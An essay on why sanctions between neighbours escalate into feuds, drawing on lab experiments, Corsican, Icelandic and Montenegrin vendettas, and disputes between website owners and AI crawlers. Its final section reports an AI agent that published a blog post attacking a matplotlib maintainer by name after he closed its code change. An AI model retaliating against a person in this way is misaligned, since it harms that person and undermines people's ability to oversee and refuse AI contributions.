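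Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2011), in *Normative Conflict & Feuds*, found that punishment was much more likely to trigger counter-punishment and start a feud when more than one norm was plausible. The published version, *Normative conflict and feuds* (2012), reports that the possibility of a feud kept cooperation going, but the losses from feuding cancelled out everything the group gained from cooperating more.

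Neighbours can often defend different rules for the same situation. If a rancher with 500 cattle shares a fence with a retired couple who grow vegetables, they could split the cost of mending it equally or according to who needs it more, and each side can defend the rule that suits it. By contrast, some experimental groups shared an understanding of when and how to punish (Rockenbach and Wolff, 2017). Ranchers in Shasta County had such an understanding about strays, which may be why a neighbour could sometimes harm an animal without starting a feud.

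Some players fine people who contribute more than they do. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers note in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that this fits poorly with the idea that costly punishment exists to make people cooperate. In the best-known comparison, from 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found large differences in how common such fines are among student groups around the world.

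Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of cooperators. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) studied a game with many possible rounds of punishment and found no evidence in the first round that players punished people who had been more cooperative than themselves. They suggest that fines on cooperators in one-round games are mostly "pre-emptive retaliation", in which a selfish player expects generous players to fine him and, because he can't respond later, fines them at the same time. This implies that denying people a chance to respond doesn't always remove the wish for revenge, and may only make them act on it sooner.

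Fining a cooperative person also does not improve his behaviour. In experiments by Denant-Boemont and colleagues, players who had contributed less than average raised their contributions after a fine, and larger fines led to larger increases. Players who had contributed more than average showed no such response. In the first period of the revenge-only version, the more they were fined, the more they cut their contributions.

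### Vendettas in Corsica

Nineteenth-century Corsica is the classic case outside the laboratory. Wilson (2019), in *Feuding, Patronage and the Courts in Nineteenth-Century Corsica*, puts the rate of crimes against the person between 1826 and 1831 at nine times that in the rest of France. He counts at least 65 distinct feuds over the century, fewer than one a year. Conflict of every kind was extremely common on the island, so even there most quarrels did not become feuds that historians could identify.

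The sociologist Roger Gould worked from Corsican court records. In *Revenge as Sanction and Solidarity Display* (2000), he considers the possibility that vengeance is a deliberate sanction against attacks by a whole group. The usual view is that culture requires people in such places to avenge every wrong. A post on the blog Broadstreet reports that Gould found revenge to be rare, which agrees with the 2004 experiment, where players left about three in four fines unanswered.

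Court records include the killings that somebody reported but leave out the insults, dead animals and uneasy truces that came before them. They are therefore better evidence of how violence spread between families than of how many grievances people let go.

The Broadstreet post describes what makes revenge in kin-based societies so dangerous. A relative may take revenge on the victim's behalf, and the person who suffers it may be a relative of the wrongdoer. If the revenge is out of proportion to the crime, counter-revenge may follow and quickly grow into a vendetta. The model shows why the number of avengers matters. If *n* people each return a share *r* of what they feel, replies fade only if

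n × r × m < 1

With *m* at 1.4, one man who returns 40 per cent of the harm he feels replies with 0.56 times the harm done to him, and the quarrel dies down. If three brothers each return 40 per cent, their combined reply is 1.68 times the original harm, and the quarrel grows with each reply, although none of them is especially vengeful.

Relatives don't always join in, however. Gould (1999), in *Collective Violence and Group Solidarity*, argues that researchers overestimate how often hostile groups fight, because they take solidarity for granted and ignore the problem of getting each member to take part. Someone whose cousin has been insulted can hope that another cousin will deal with it, which keeps *n* small.

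In Shasta County, where retaliation fell on livestock, a dispute over one bull had only one obvious person to avenge it.

Two conditions appear both in the experiments and in the accounts of vendettas:

- The punished side can find someone to hit back at. Players in the experiments knew who had fined them, or guessed, and a Corsican family could reply through any of its members.
- The punished side thinks the penalty unjust or too heavy. Conflicting norms produced this belief in the laboratory, and disproportionate revenge produces it in a blood feud.

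Kin groups appear only in the Corsican evidence, since players in these experiments acted for themselves. The experiments ended after an hour or two, and the worst anyone could do was take away some money. They can show how feuds begin and what losses they cause, but they are much weaker evidence of how long real feuds last.

Field experiments suggest that fear of retaliation also affects people who are not in a feud. In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) observed how strangers responded to breaches of everyday norms. When the breach was worse, people were no more likely to confront the offender or refuse to help them, and they were more worried about counter-punishment. If neighbours react the same way, fear of retaliation may protect the worst offenders from heavier sanctions.

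Being stronger than the victim doesn't make an offender safe either. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* points out that experiments usually fix how much harm each side can do, whereas in real disputes people can arm themselves. Many accounts of homicide describe an argument that turned deadly when one person went to get a weapon. Ellis had far more money, men and cattle than Heinz, but Heinz responded to the cows in his driveway by buying a shotgun.

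## What prevents or ends a feud

The quarrel between Heinz and Ellis ended only because both men moved away. Neighbours who intend to stay can forgive each other, keep apart or agree on a payment. If none of that works, they need other people to mediate, restrain the more aggressive people on each side, or just witness who punished whom and why. These remedies deal with different causes of escalation, so one that settles one quarrel may not help with another.

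### Forgiving some of the time

Forgiveness can end a feud that began with a mistake. When Jones mixed up the dates and failed to help Smith with a fence, they took turns refusing to help each other for years because both followed tit-for-tat. Frozen Evolution, a book on evolutionary biology, notes that the same thing happens when one side misreads a friendly act as a betrayal. A person who follows *generous tit-for-tat* always cooperates after the other has cooperated, and sometimes, at random, cooperates after a refusal.

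How often should he forgive? In the usual version of the game, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who refuse get 1 each. If only one refuses, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose Jones refuses once on purpose and then goes back to cooperating. He gains 2 points, because he gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round Smith either forgives him, and Jones gets his usual 3, or refuses, and Jones gets 0. If Smith forgives with probability *f*, the trick doesn't pay as long as

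3 × (1 − f) ≥ 2

so *f* can be at most one third.

Smith also has to guard against someone who refuses every time. That person gets 5 whenever Smith forgives and 1 whenever he doesn't, an average of 1 + 4*f*, which is less than 3 as long as *f* is below one half. The first limit is stricter, so Smith should forgive at most one third of the time. He shouldn't forgive less often than that, because quarrels that start by accident would last longer.

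| Chance of forgiving a refusal | Further refusals after one mistake, on average | What a deliberate refusal brings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No end | Loses 1 point |
| 1 in 5 | 4 | Loses 0.4 |
| 1 in 3 | 2 | Breaks even |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | Gains 0.5 |
| 4 in 5 | 0.25 | Gains 1.4 |

The best rate of forgiveness depends on the payoffs. If Jones refuses to help with a fence, he saves $20 but risks losing help worth $100, so Smith can forgive up to four refusals in five without giving Jones a reason to exploit him. Neighbours who do each other large favours at little cost can therefore be very forgiving. With the points above, a 10 per cent chance that the two will never deal with each other again lowers the safe rate from 33 to about 26 per cent, because Jones may leave before Smith can refuse him.

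Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund let many strategies compete in a 1992 simulation. Players who almost always refused to cooperate did best at first. A strategy close to tit-for-tat then spread, and later one that forgave about a third of refusals replaced it. The forgiving strategy spread only after stricter players had driven out most of those who would have exploited it.

Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that about 30 per cent of their players roughly followed generous tit-for-tat, a forgiving strategy. The rest were closer to "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating a move that worked well and changing one that didn't. The forgiving players did better when the two sides took turns, as neighbours do when they exchange favours.

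Forgiving at random keeps a neighbour from predicting which refusals will go unpunished. If Smith forgave exactly every third refusal, Jones would know which one to risk. Real neighbours can do better than random forgiveness by listening to the excuse and checking whether the fence gets mended. Forgiveness doesn't help much when the two disagree about the norm, because someone who believes he has done nothing wrong will accept it and do the same thing again.

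### Keeping apart

A victim who can't forgive may want nothing more to do with the other person. Avoidance can end a quarrel because it removes occasions for new offences, and neither side has to admit anything. It works best when all their dealings are voluntary. Friends, for example, can stop visiting, and roommates can move out.

Avoidance may make clashes over a boundary rarer but more severe. Two ranchers can stop lending each other trailers, but their cattle will still get through the fence. If the ranchers no longer speak, neither hears the apology that would show a stray was an accident. They also have no favours left to withdraw, so they have already used up the mild sanctions.

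Neighbours can keep apart more easily if they share no water, road or fence, or if they can afford a barrier. Ellis's three miles of fence may have cost $10,000, or about $3,300 a mile. At that rate, fencing a square plot of twenty acres, the size of Heinz's, would cost about $2,400, more than three times the $750 Heinz claimed from Ellis.

Moving away is the only complete way to avoid a neighbour, and it is hardest for families who have lived in a place longest. They also have the most to lose from a long quarrel, so they have good reason to look for a settlement.

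### Paying for the harm

A payment deals with the victim's belief that he is still owed something. In the earlier example, one man does $30 of damage and the other feels it as $42 of damage. If they agree on $36, each is $6 worse off than he thinks fair. If they don't agree and each returns 60 per cent of what he feels, they will do another $158 of harm between them before the quarrel dies out.

Medieval Iceland had no king or army to impose an agreement, but Byock's *Viking Age Iceland* (2024) describes courts and legal customs that limited its blood feuds. William Ian Miller, a legal scholar who studied feuds through the Icelandic sagas, argues in *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990) that a man often couldn't get even without outdoing his opponent. In the model of replies, each man does this by adding an extra $10 to show he isn't afraid.

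In *Thorstein the Staff-Struck*, one of the tales Miller discusses, a servant named Thord hits Thorstein with a horse prod at a horse fight. Thorstein lets it pass, as a Shasta rancher might, but people give him a mocking nickname and his father taunts him. He asks Thord whether the blow was an accident and whether he will pay compensation. Thord jeers at him, and Thorstein kills him. Thord's master, Bjarni, later sends two men after Thorstein, who kills them both. When people start to gossip about Bjarni too, he goes to fight Thorstein himself. They fight for a long time, pausing to drink and to change swords, and then agree that Thorstein will serve Bjarni in place of the three dead men and Bjarni will provide for Thorstein's old father.

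The terms repaid Bjarni in kind for the labour he had lost. Both men also kept their reputations, since nobody could say that either had been afraid to fight. They settled without a third party, but only after three deaths.

Icelanders also had a custom called *sjálfdæmi*, or self-judgment, in which one side let the other set the terms. *Dispute Resolution in the Sagas (1984)* shows that self-judgment could be part of a direct or an arbitrated settlement, and that people sometimes rejected it. The offer honours the victim, and it risks little if he cares what others will think of a greedy award. Frank Ellis's offer of hay to Larry Brennan was a similar gesture.

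When the two sides couldn't talk, Icelanders turned to advocates and arbitrators, who took over the quarrel. Byock thinks this tended to cool tempers. Arbitrators also set the value of the harm, and because neither side had chosen the figure, both could give way without appearing to yield to an enemy.

*Njal's Saga* shows how such a settlement could still fail. After Njal's sons killed a chieftain named Hoskuld, each side named six arbitrators. The arbitrators set the price at three times the usual compensation for a man, to be paid in full at the assembly, and offered to pay half of it themselves. Njal put a silk cloak on top of the silver. Flosi, who led Hoskuld's side, asked who had given it, and one of Njal's sons answered by insulting Flosi's manhood. Because of this public insult, Flosi refused the money despite the generous price, and his men later burned Njal's house with the family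 inside.

Icelanders wrote these sagas down two centuries or more after the events, so the sagas are much better evidence of how people thought settlements worked than of how often settlements succeeded.

Feuding families in Montenegro had a formal procedure for settlement, which the anthropologist Christopher Boehm studied in the archives and in the field from 1964 to 1966. According to his *Blood Revenge* (1984), respected men chosen from both sides acted as a court. They compared each side's dead and wounded and set a payment for the difference, so a family that had lost three men to the other's two might receive compensation for one. At a public ceremony, the killer then approached the dead man's relatives in a humble posture with the murder weapon hung round his neck, and they raised him up and embraced him.

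The ceremony of *umir*, or peace settlement, let the victim's family end the feud without looking weak, because everyone had seen the other side humble itself. Stanimirović and Divac (2025) argue in *Blood Feuds in Serbia, Montenegro, and Albania Over the Past Two Centuries* that the same culture of honour shaped both the revenge and the settlement.

Boehm thought feuding was a way of managing conflict, because its rules limited the killing and left room for a settlement. Otterbein asks whether feuding resolves disputes or keeps them going. The settlement procedure shows that families could make peace, but not how many did or how many people had died by then.

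Heinz's settlement with Ellis did little for either man's standing, because an insurer paid it and Ellis didn't have to admit he was wrong.

### Punishing one's own side

Compensation is hard to arrange when the victim can't tell who wronged him, as when a ranchette owner couldn't read a brand. *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, models this problem by assuming that people know the records of members of their own group but can't tell members of the other group apart.

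Fearon and Laitin found two ways for two groups to stay at peace. In a *spiral equilibrium*, cooperation between the groups breaks down if a member of one cheats a member of the other, and fear of this keeps people honest. In *in-group policing*, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the offender's own group to identify and punish him. Both are equilibria, meaning nobody gains by departing from the pattern while everyone else keeps to it.

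A simplified version shows when each is stable. Suppose an honest dealing is worth $20 to each person, cheating brings a one-time extra gain of $100, and everyone expects 50 more dealings, worth $1,000 in all. Let *s* be the share of those dealings with the other group.

- If cheating ends all dealings between the groups, the cheat loses *s* × $1,000. This deters him only if *s* is above 10 per cent.
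- If his own group shuns him for good, he loses (1 − *s*) × $1,000, which deters him as long as *s* is below 90 per cent. If it shuns him for only his next ten dealings, *s* has to be below 50 per cent.

The spiral threat therefore works only if people deal with the other group fairly often. Policing works only if people depend on their own group, the group knows who the culprit was and is willing to punish him, and the other group believes that it will.

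The two arrangements differ most after a mistake. Suppose that each group has 200 members and *s* is 20 per cent. If one person cheats, or seems to have cheated, and the groups break off relations for good, all 400 people lose $200 each, or $80,000 in total. If each group polices its own members instead, the other group carries on as before and only the culprit is punished. If revenge keeps feuds going, policing also leaves much less of it, because the culprit's relatives punish him instead of joining in.

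Norman Wagoner's warnings to the Shasta ranchers gave them a reason to restrain the offender, because the threatened closure would apply to everyone.

### Letting everyone see who punished whom

Counter-punishment does the most damage when the punished person thinks the penalty was unfair, and other people's opinions can change his mind. *In Broad Daylight* (Kamei and Putterman, 2015) tested this with 324 students at Brown University. Groups of four played the usual contribution game for 15 periods. Each point a player spent on a fine took three from the target. The researchers varied what players learned about fines, whether they had a separate round for hitting back, and whether they saw reminders of past behaviour.

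| What players learned about fines | Separate round for hitting back | Reminders | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not who fined whom (fixed labels) | No | No | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Who fined whom | No | Yes | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| Who fined whom | Yes | No | 14.9 | 26.4 |
| Who fined whom | Yes | Yes | 18.3 | 29.5 |
| Not who fined whom (changing labels) | No | No | 14.5 | 26.6 |
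| Only who fined them | No | Yes | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| Only who fined them | Yes | No | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Only who fined them | Yes | Yes | 13.7 | 26.6 |

Groups did best when players had full information, reminders and a separate round in which to retaliate. They did better than groups with fixed labels and no such information, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Groups did worst when players knew only who had fined them and could retaliate at once.

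In the best version, where players had full information, they retaliated after only 5.6 per cent of the fines that a more generous player had imposed on a less generous one. For each point of the original fine, retaliation was about fifteen times heavier against people who had fined someone at least as generous as themselves than against people who had fined someone less generous. In the worst version, retaliation was lighter against the first group than the second. These comparisons rest on few cases, but they suggest that players with full information retaliated mainly against people who had fined them unfairly.

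The researchers looked for bystanders who punished unfair fines and found hardly any. They suspect instead that players learned what the group thought deserved a fine by seeing everyone's fines. This is a guess, because the versions with full information also kept players' labels fixed and let anyone fine anyone.

Some players with full information but no reminders postponed their fines until the second round, when nobody would learn who had imposed them. People who fear revenge will look for chances to punish others anonymously.

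Having to wait also seemed to help. Where players knew only who had fined them, contributions averaged 16.5 if they had to contribute again before replying, and 10.3 if they could reply at once. Part of the difference may be due to the reminders, which only the players who had to wait saw. Two neighbours can delay without anyone's help by agreeing, or deciding for themselves, not to answer an injury on the day it happens.

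In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had 336 students at the University of York play a game in which they could fine each other and retaliate. Some played alone, and others played in teams of three that discussed each decision for a minute in an online chat. Fines did not reliably raise contributions in either case. Players who had fined below-average contributors lost an average of 1.9 points to retaliation, and those who had fined other contributors lost 2.6, but the difference could easily be chance. Two coders sorted the chat messages by motive, and only emotion reliably predicted retaliation.

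The teams are a small test of whether companions restrain an angry person. Members shared the cost of retaliating and had a minute to argue against it, yet teams retaliated much as individuals did. Companions may need a stronger reason to intervene than a shared cost, such as Fearon and Laitin's threat that the whole group will suffer.

All these players knew exactly what everybody had contributed. *Self governance in noisy social dilemmas* cites experiments in which players had imperfect information about contributions, and they fined the wrong people so much more often that the power to punish did less good or even harm. In a ranching district, the shooting of a steer is easier to notice than its earlier nights in somebody's hay. Neighbours who hear only about the shooting may therefore side with the steer's owner, unless the shooter told people about the earlier visits at the time.

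## How website owners sanction AI crawlers

Website owners have to sanction visitors that may give no name or someone else's, whereas a rancher can at least see the steer he shoots, even if he mistakes its owner. Many of these visitors are *crawlers*, programs that go from page to page and copy what they find. Search engines have long used crawlers to build their indexes. AI companies now use them to collect text for training models, or to look something up while a model answers a question. The firm that runs a crawler, and can change or stop it, is its *operator*.

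Copying a page doesn't remove it, whereas a stray cow eats the neighbour's grass. But heavy crawling can slow a site or take it offline, and a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never visit the page it came from. Owners respond by posting a notice, complaining in public, blocking the crawler, charging for access, wasting the crawler's time, and suing its operator.

### The notice in robots.txt

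The mildest step is robots.txt, a public text file at the top level of a website where the owner lists crawlers by name and the pages each should leave alone. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, published it as a standard in 2022. The Rio Times' *How Publishers Can Protect Content From AI* explains that, as the standard states, these rules do not control access, so a crawler that never reads the file still gets the pages.

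Search engines had good reasons to obey robots.txt. The file kept them from overloading sites and steered them away from useless pages, such as endless calendars. Search engines also sent readers to the sites they copied, so most owners welcomed them.

AI companies' crawlers changed what website owners wanted from robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three large collections of text used to train AI models, using archived copies of each site from January 2016 to April 2024. For each collection, it measured the share of text from sites that completely barred at least one of a set of crawlers run by AI developers and web archives.

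That share rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent in April 2024. Among the largest sites it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year, and among large news sites from 3 to nearly 45 per cent. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced names for their AI crawling, GPTBot and Google-Extended, which owners could then list in the file. These figures measure how many owners posted notices, not whether anyone obeyed them.

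### How far crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots obeyed robots.txt notices on their own university's websites. They recorded about 3.9 million requests to 36 sites over 40 days in February and March 2025, including visits from 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site they also posted three increasingly strict notices, each for two weeks. The first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second allowed most of them into only one folder, and the third told most of them to stay out. Eight bots, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two.

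The researchers scored each bot by the share of its behaviour that complied. Under the full ban, for example, the score was the share of a bot's requests that were for robots.txt. The average score was 62 per cent for the waiting time, 31 per cent for the single folder and 26 per cent for the full ban.

| Bot and operator | Did the researchers record a promise to obey? | Wait 30 seconds | One folder only | Full ban |
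|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

A bot's promise to obey robots.txt is a fairly good guide to whether it will. The researchers list individual results for 28 bots and record a promise for 18 of them. Under the full ban, 11 of those 18 scored above 90 per cent, while none of the ten without a recorded promise scored above 38 per cent. One of those ten is PerplexityBot, although Perplexity had said publicly in 2024 that this crawler respected robots.txt. The researchers also cite a smaller study in which six AI bots that had promised to obey did so, while Bytespider,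 which had made no promise, did not.

The differences between bots are more reliable than the averages. Many bots waited 30 seconds between pages before being asked, so the first score partly reflects what they already did. The notices ran one after another on a single site, so anything else that changed over those weeks could have affected the later scores. Some bots that appeared to break a promise may have been impostors using a reputable bot's name.

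In many cases, the crawler probably didn't read the notice. Fifteen of the 47 bots in the full-ban test never looked at robots.txt while the ban was in force. Fewer than 40 per cent of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week. A rancher who telephones about a stray knows that the owner has heard him and usually gets a reply, but a website owner who edits robots.txt gets no confirmation or reply, and so can't tell whether a crawler has disobeyed the file or not seen it.

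### Naming an operator in public

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare, whose network stands between about a fifth of the world's websites and their visitors, publicly accused the AI search company Perplexity in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025). Cloudflare reported that customers had barred Perplexity's crawlers but found that Perplexity still had their content. Cloudflare then set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, told all bots to stay out, asked Perplexity about the sites, and got detailed answers. When it ran the same test on ChatGPT, its crawler read the notice and stopped.

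Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and blocked its undeclared traffic, which Cloudflare estimated at 3 to 6 million requests a day. It extended the new blocking rule to all its customers, including those on free plans.

Perplexity replied the same day, according to AppleInsider. In *Agents or Bots?* (2025), it argued that its software fetches a page only when a person asks a question that needs it, and does not keep the page or train on it, so rules for crawlers shouldn't apply. It also said that Cloudflare had counted traffic from BrowserBase, an unrelated service, as Perplexity's, and that Perplexity used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. That would be at most 1.5 per cent of the traffic Cloudflare complained about. Perplexity suggested that Cloudflare might simply have wanted publicity.

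The BrowserBase explanation, if true, addresses the size of the traffic but not how Perplexity could describe the test sites. The argument about user requests does explain that, since Cloudflare had asked Perplexity to describe them. The two companies therefore disagreed mainly about the norm, which was whether a notice to robots applies to a program acting on a person's request. Ellis and his neighbours similarly disagreed about the norm for unfenced land.

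Other operators have since taken a position close to Perplexity's. OpenAI now warns in its documentation that visits started by ChatGPT users may not follow robots.txt, and Meta says the same about a crawler that fetches links on request. In 2025, Cloudflare had praised OpenAI for stopping when robots.txt disallowed such a visit.

There is little evidence that Cloudflare's public accusation changed Perplexity's behaviour, and Perplexity did not apologise. The accusation did help Cloudflare's customers, because it came with a block on Perplexity's crawlers. In Munoz and Nikiforakis's experiment, people were less likely to counter-punish a third party than the person they had injured. Cloudflare was a third party, but it sells protection against bots, so it was predictable that Perplexity would suspect a hidden motive.

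### Blocking and charging

Website owners can block AI crawlers from accessing their pages. In the summer of 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for its customers, and by August more than two and a half million websites had used its tools to refuse AI training. In July 2026, the company announced that from 15 September it would by default block AI training bots from pages with advertisements (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*).

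Like a fence, a block works mostly by removing *g*, the gain from a violation, in the condition *p* × *S* > *g*. A default block also goes against the principle of graduated sanctions, because it applies to operators with a perfect record as well as to known offenders. Only Perplexity's removal from the verified list depended on the operator's conduct.

Blocking lets website owners charge crawlers for access. Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (2026) describes a scheme in which the owner sets a minimum price, the crawler sets a maximum bid, and the crawler gets the page if the bid is high enough. Cloudflare has also opened a waiting list for a service that would let customers charge for any page or dataset (Lohe, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, 2026). Unlike Shasta ranchers, who thought it unneighbourly to demand money, publishers want to be paid, and many of them see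 a block as the start of a negotiation.

Neil Vogel, chief executive of the publisher People Inc, told investors that AI companies were "really coming to the table" because his company could block them. Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals* reports similar claims from Cloudflare. Both People Inc and Cloudflare gain if people believe these claims, and nobody has compared the deals of publishers who block crawlers with those of publishers who don't. The first charging scheme, which set a fee for each crawl, was still in closed testing in August 2026, a year after Cloudflare announced it.

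### Wasting a crawler's time

Some owners instead make crawlers waste time or computing power. Kim and colleagues mention two methods but tested neither. One is *proof of work*, which makes a visitor's computer solve a calculation before it receives a page. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a proof-of-work tool, after crawlers had overloaded a server. The other is a *tarpit*, which serves an endless supply of fake pages. In March 2025 Cloudflare began offering a similar tool that serves machine-written pages to crawlers that ignore the rules.

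The cost to a crawler may be small. If each page requires one second of computing, copying a million pages takes about 278 hours of processor time, or $14 at 5 cents an hour. The requirement may stop a program too simple to do the calculation, but it won't deter a wealthy operator that wants the pages. It also delays a person who reads twenty pages by twenty seconds.

An owner can make a tarpit more selective by putting it in a folder that robots.txt places off limits, so that only crawlers that ignore the notice reach it. This resembles the rancher's warning that a bull will be shot if it comes back, except that the crawler's operator may never notice the punishment. Serving the fake pages also uses the owner's server resources, and there is no good measurement of whether tarpits change any operator's behaviour.

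### Lawsuits

American courts have so far given robots.txt little force. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had encouraged website owners to use the file and then set its own crawler to ignore it. The claim relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get round a technical measure that effectively controls access to a work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025 and compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass".

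Three days later Judge Stein refused to let Ziff Davis try again. Stein (2025) reasoned in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* that a robots.txt file stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker chooses to have it read and obey the file. He assumed the allegations were true without deciding whether they were. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the ruling covers only this statute and leaves open whether ignoring the file could count as trespass on a website's computers.

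Google's claims under the same statute against SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results, have also failed so far. A federal court dismissed them in July 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*) and dismissed an amended version in November. The judge gave Google until 30 November to amend again and did not declare the copying lawful, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026). Reddit, however, is suing both SerpApi and Perplexity over posts taken from Google's results, and on 31 July a judge in Manhattan let most of that case go ahead (Weld, 2026, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*).

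Owners have done better after telling one operator directly to stop. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 over the use of its posts to train Claude, and in September 2026 a San Francisco judge let most of the claims proceed. According to National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026), the claim of intentional interference survived because Reddit alleged that Anthropic kept copying after being told it had no permission. The claim of trespass on Reddit's computers did not survive, though Reddit may amend it.

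Amazon also began with a letter, demanding that Perplexity keep its shopping assistant, Comet, out of Amazon's store. It sued in November 2025, and on 9 March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stay out. Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* explains that she relied on a 2016 decision that a platform can withdraw a third party's permission to access it, even when the platform's own users have authorised that access. An appeals court suspended her order while it considers the case. Its ruling could settle the legal question behind Cloudflare and Perplexity's public dispute about errands for users.

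None of these rulings is a final judgment that an operator is liable for ignoring an owner's wishes. Suits over copying for training also depend on copyright law, and American courts disagree about how far it permits such copying.

### Why neighbours have it easier

Gossip and retaliation work between neighbours only if someone can trace the crossing, and a crawler's name is much easier to fake than a cattle brand. Of the 19,250 labels that visitors used to identify themselves, Kim and colleagues could match only 405 to known bots, although those bots made 42 per cent of the visits. Many of the remaining labels belonged to ordinary browsers, and it is unknown how many belonged to crawlers. Cloudflare wants operators to sign their requests under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, as ChatGPT's agent already does, and the Internet Engineering Task Force is working on extensions to robots.txt.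 Both would mainly help owners recognise operators who are willing to identify themselves.

Reputation also restrains operators unevenly. Companies that sell AI to the public and have promised to obey robots.txt risk their reputations if they break that promise, and their bots mostly obeyed the full ban. The operator of an anonymous crawler has no public reputation to lose. Owners therefore find it easiest to sanction the operators who are already more likely to comply.

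The exchange between website owners and AI crawlers is seldom mutual. Older search engines copied pages but sent readers back, while a company that trains a model may send back nothing. Among the largest sites in one of Longpre's collections, those that completely barred OpenAI's crawlers supplied 25.9 per cent of the text, and those that barred Google's search crawler only 1 per cent. Owners seem to tolerate copying by a crawler they need, as farmers might tolerate a neighbour who owns the only hay baler. Vogel said People Inc couldn't block Google because Google used the same crawler for search and AI.

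Publishers also cannot easily enforce the old exchange of articles for search traffic. Penske, which owns Rolling Stone, argued that Google had in effect forced it to make this trade. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* reports that Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case because "an expectation is not an agreement". Ranchers had no written agreement to return stray animals either, but they could later withhold favours from a neighbour who kept them.

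The sanctions also affect people who copied nothing. Sites supplying 13.3 per cent of the text in the same sample barred Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive whose copies AI developers have used for training, and sites supplying 3.2 per cent barred the Internet Archive. Researchers who rely on these archives lose access to those pages. Readers have to pass more checks before they see a page, and Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, complains that toll booths meant for AI companies also lock out everyone else.

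Small sites have the fewest choices. To keep robots.txt current, they have to know the name of every new crawler, and most can't realistically sue. Many depend on a company like Cloudflare, which has interests of its own. In March 2026 Cloudflare launched a crawler that could copy a whole website with one request, and some publishers found they couldn't block it. Cloudflare apologised and fixed the fault within days, according to Digiday's *Cloudflare's compliant crawler highlights tension*. By then its customers had six different places to specify which bots to block.

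## What graduated sanctions between people and AI agents would require

An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts through tools, such as browsing, running code or sending messages. It can harm its neighbours in more ways than a crawler, which only copies pages, and it can also retaliate.

Ranchers in Shasta County could graduate their sanctions because of conditions that nobody had to design, such as brands on cattle and neighbours who stayed for years. Between people and AI agents, somebody would have to build the equivalents:

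1. a boundary that both sides can read;
2. an agent that people can trace to its operator;
3. someone with something to lose;
4. a memory of past crossings;
5. sanctions of several sizes;
6. a limit on retaliation;
7. a neutral judge.

This list is inferred from the evidence about neighbours and shared resources, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Several incidents in 2026 show what happens when some items are missing.

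### A boundary both sides can read

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code change proposed by the account crabby-rathbun. According to Willison (2026), the change answered a task labelled "Good first issue", which open-source projects use to mark small jobs suited to newcomers. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent running on OpenClaw, which lets an AI model use online accounts with little supervision. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name.

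According to Mossdorf's *WTF*, Shambaugh had given a reason for closing the change, beginning with a reference to the agent's own website. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused him of "gatekeeping". The two sides disagreed about the norm. Projects often set easy tasks aside so that people can learn from them, and a program that completes one uses it up even if its code is good. A human newcomer may learn this by watching how the project works. An agent is more likely to follow the rule if the project writes it down, although it can still ignore a written rule, as website owners have found with robots.txt.

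The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued, in a series of essays that began in 2022, that boundaries could be a basis for cooperation between people and AI systems. Living things keep their insides apart from their surroundings with boundaries that range from cell membranes to national borders. Two very different beings might recognise and respect such boundaries without sharing many values.

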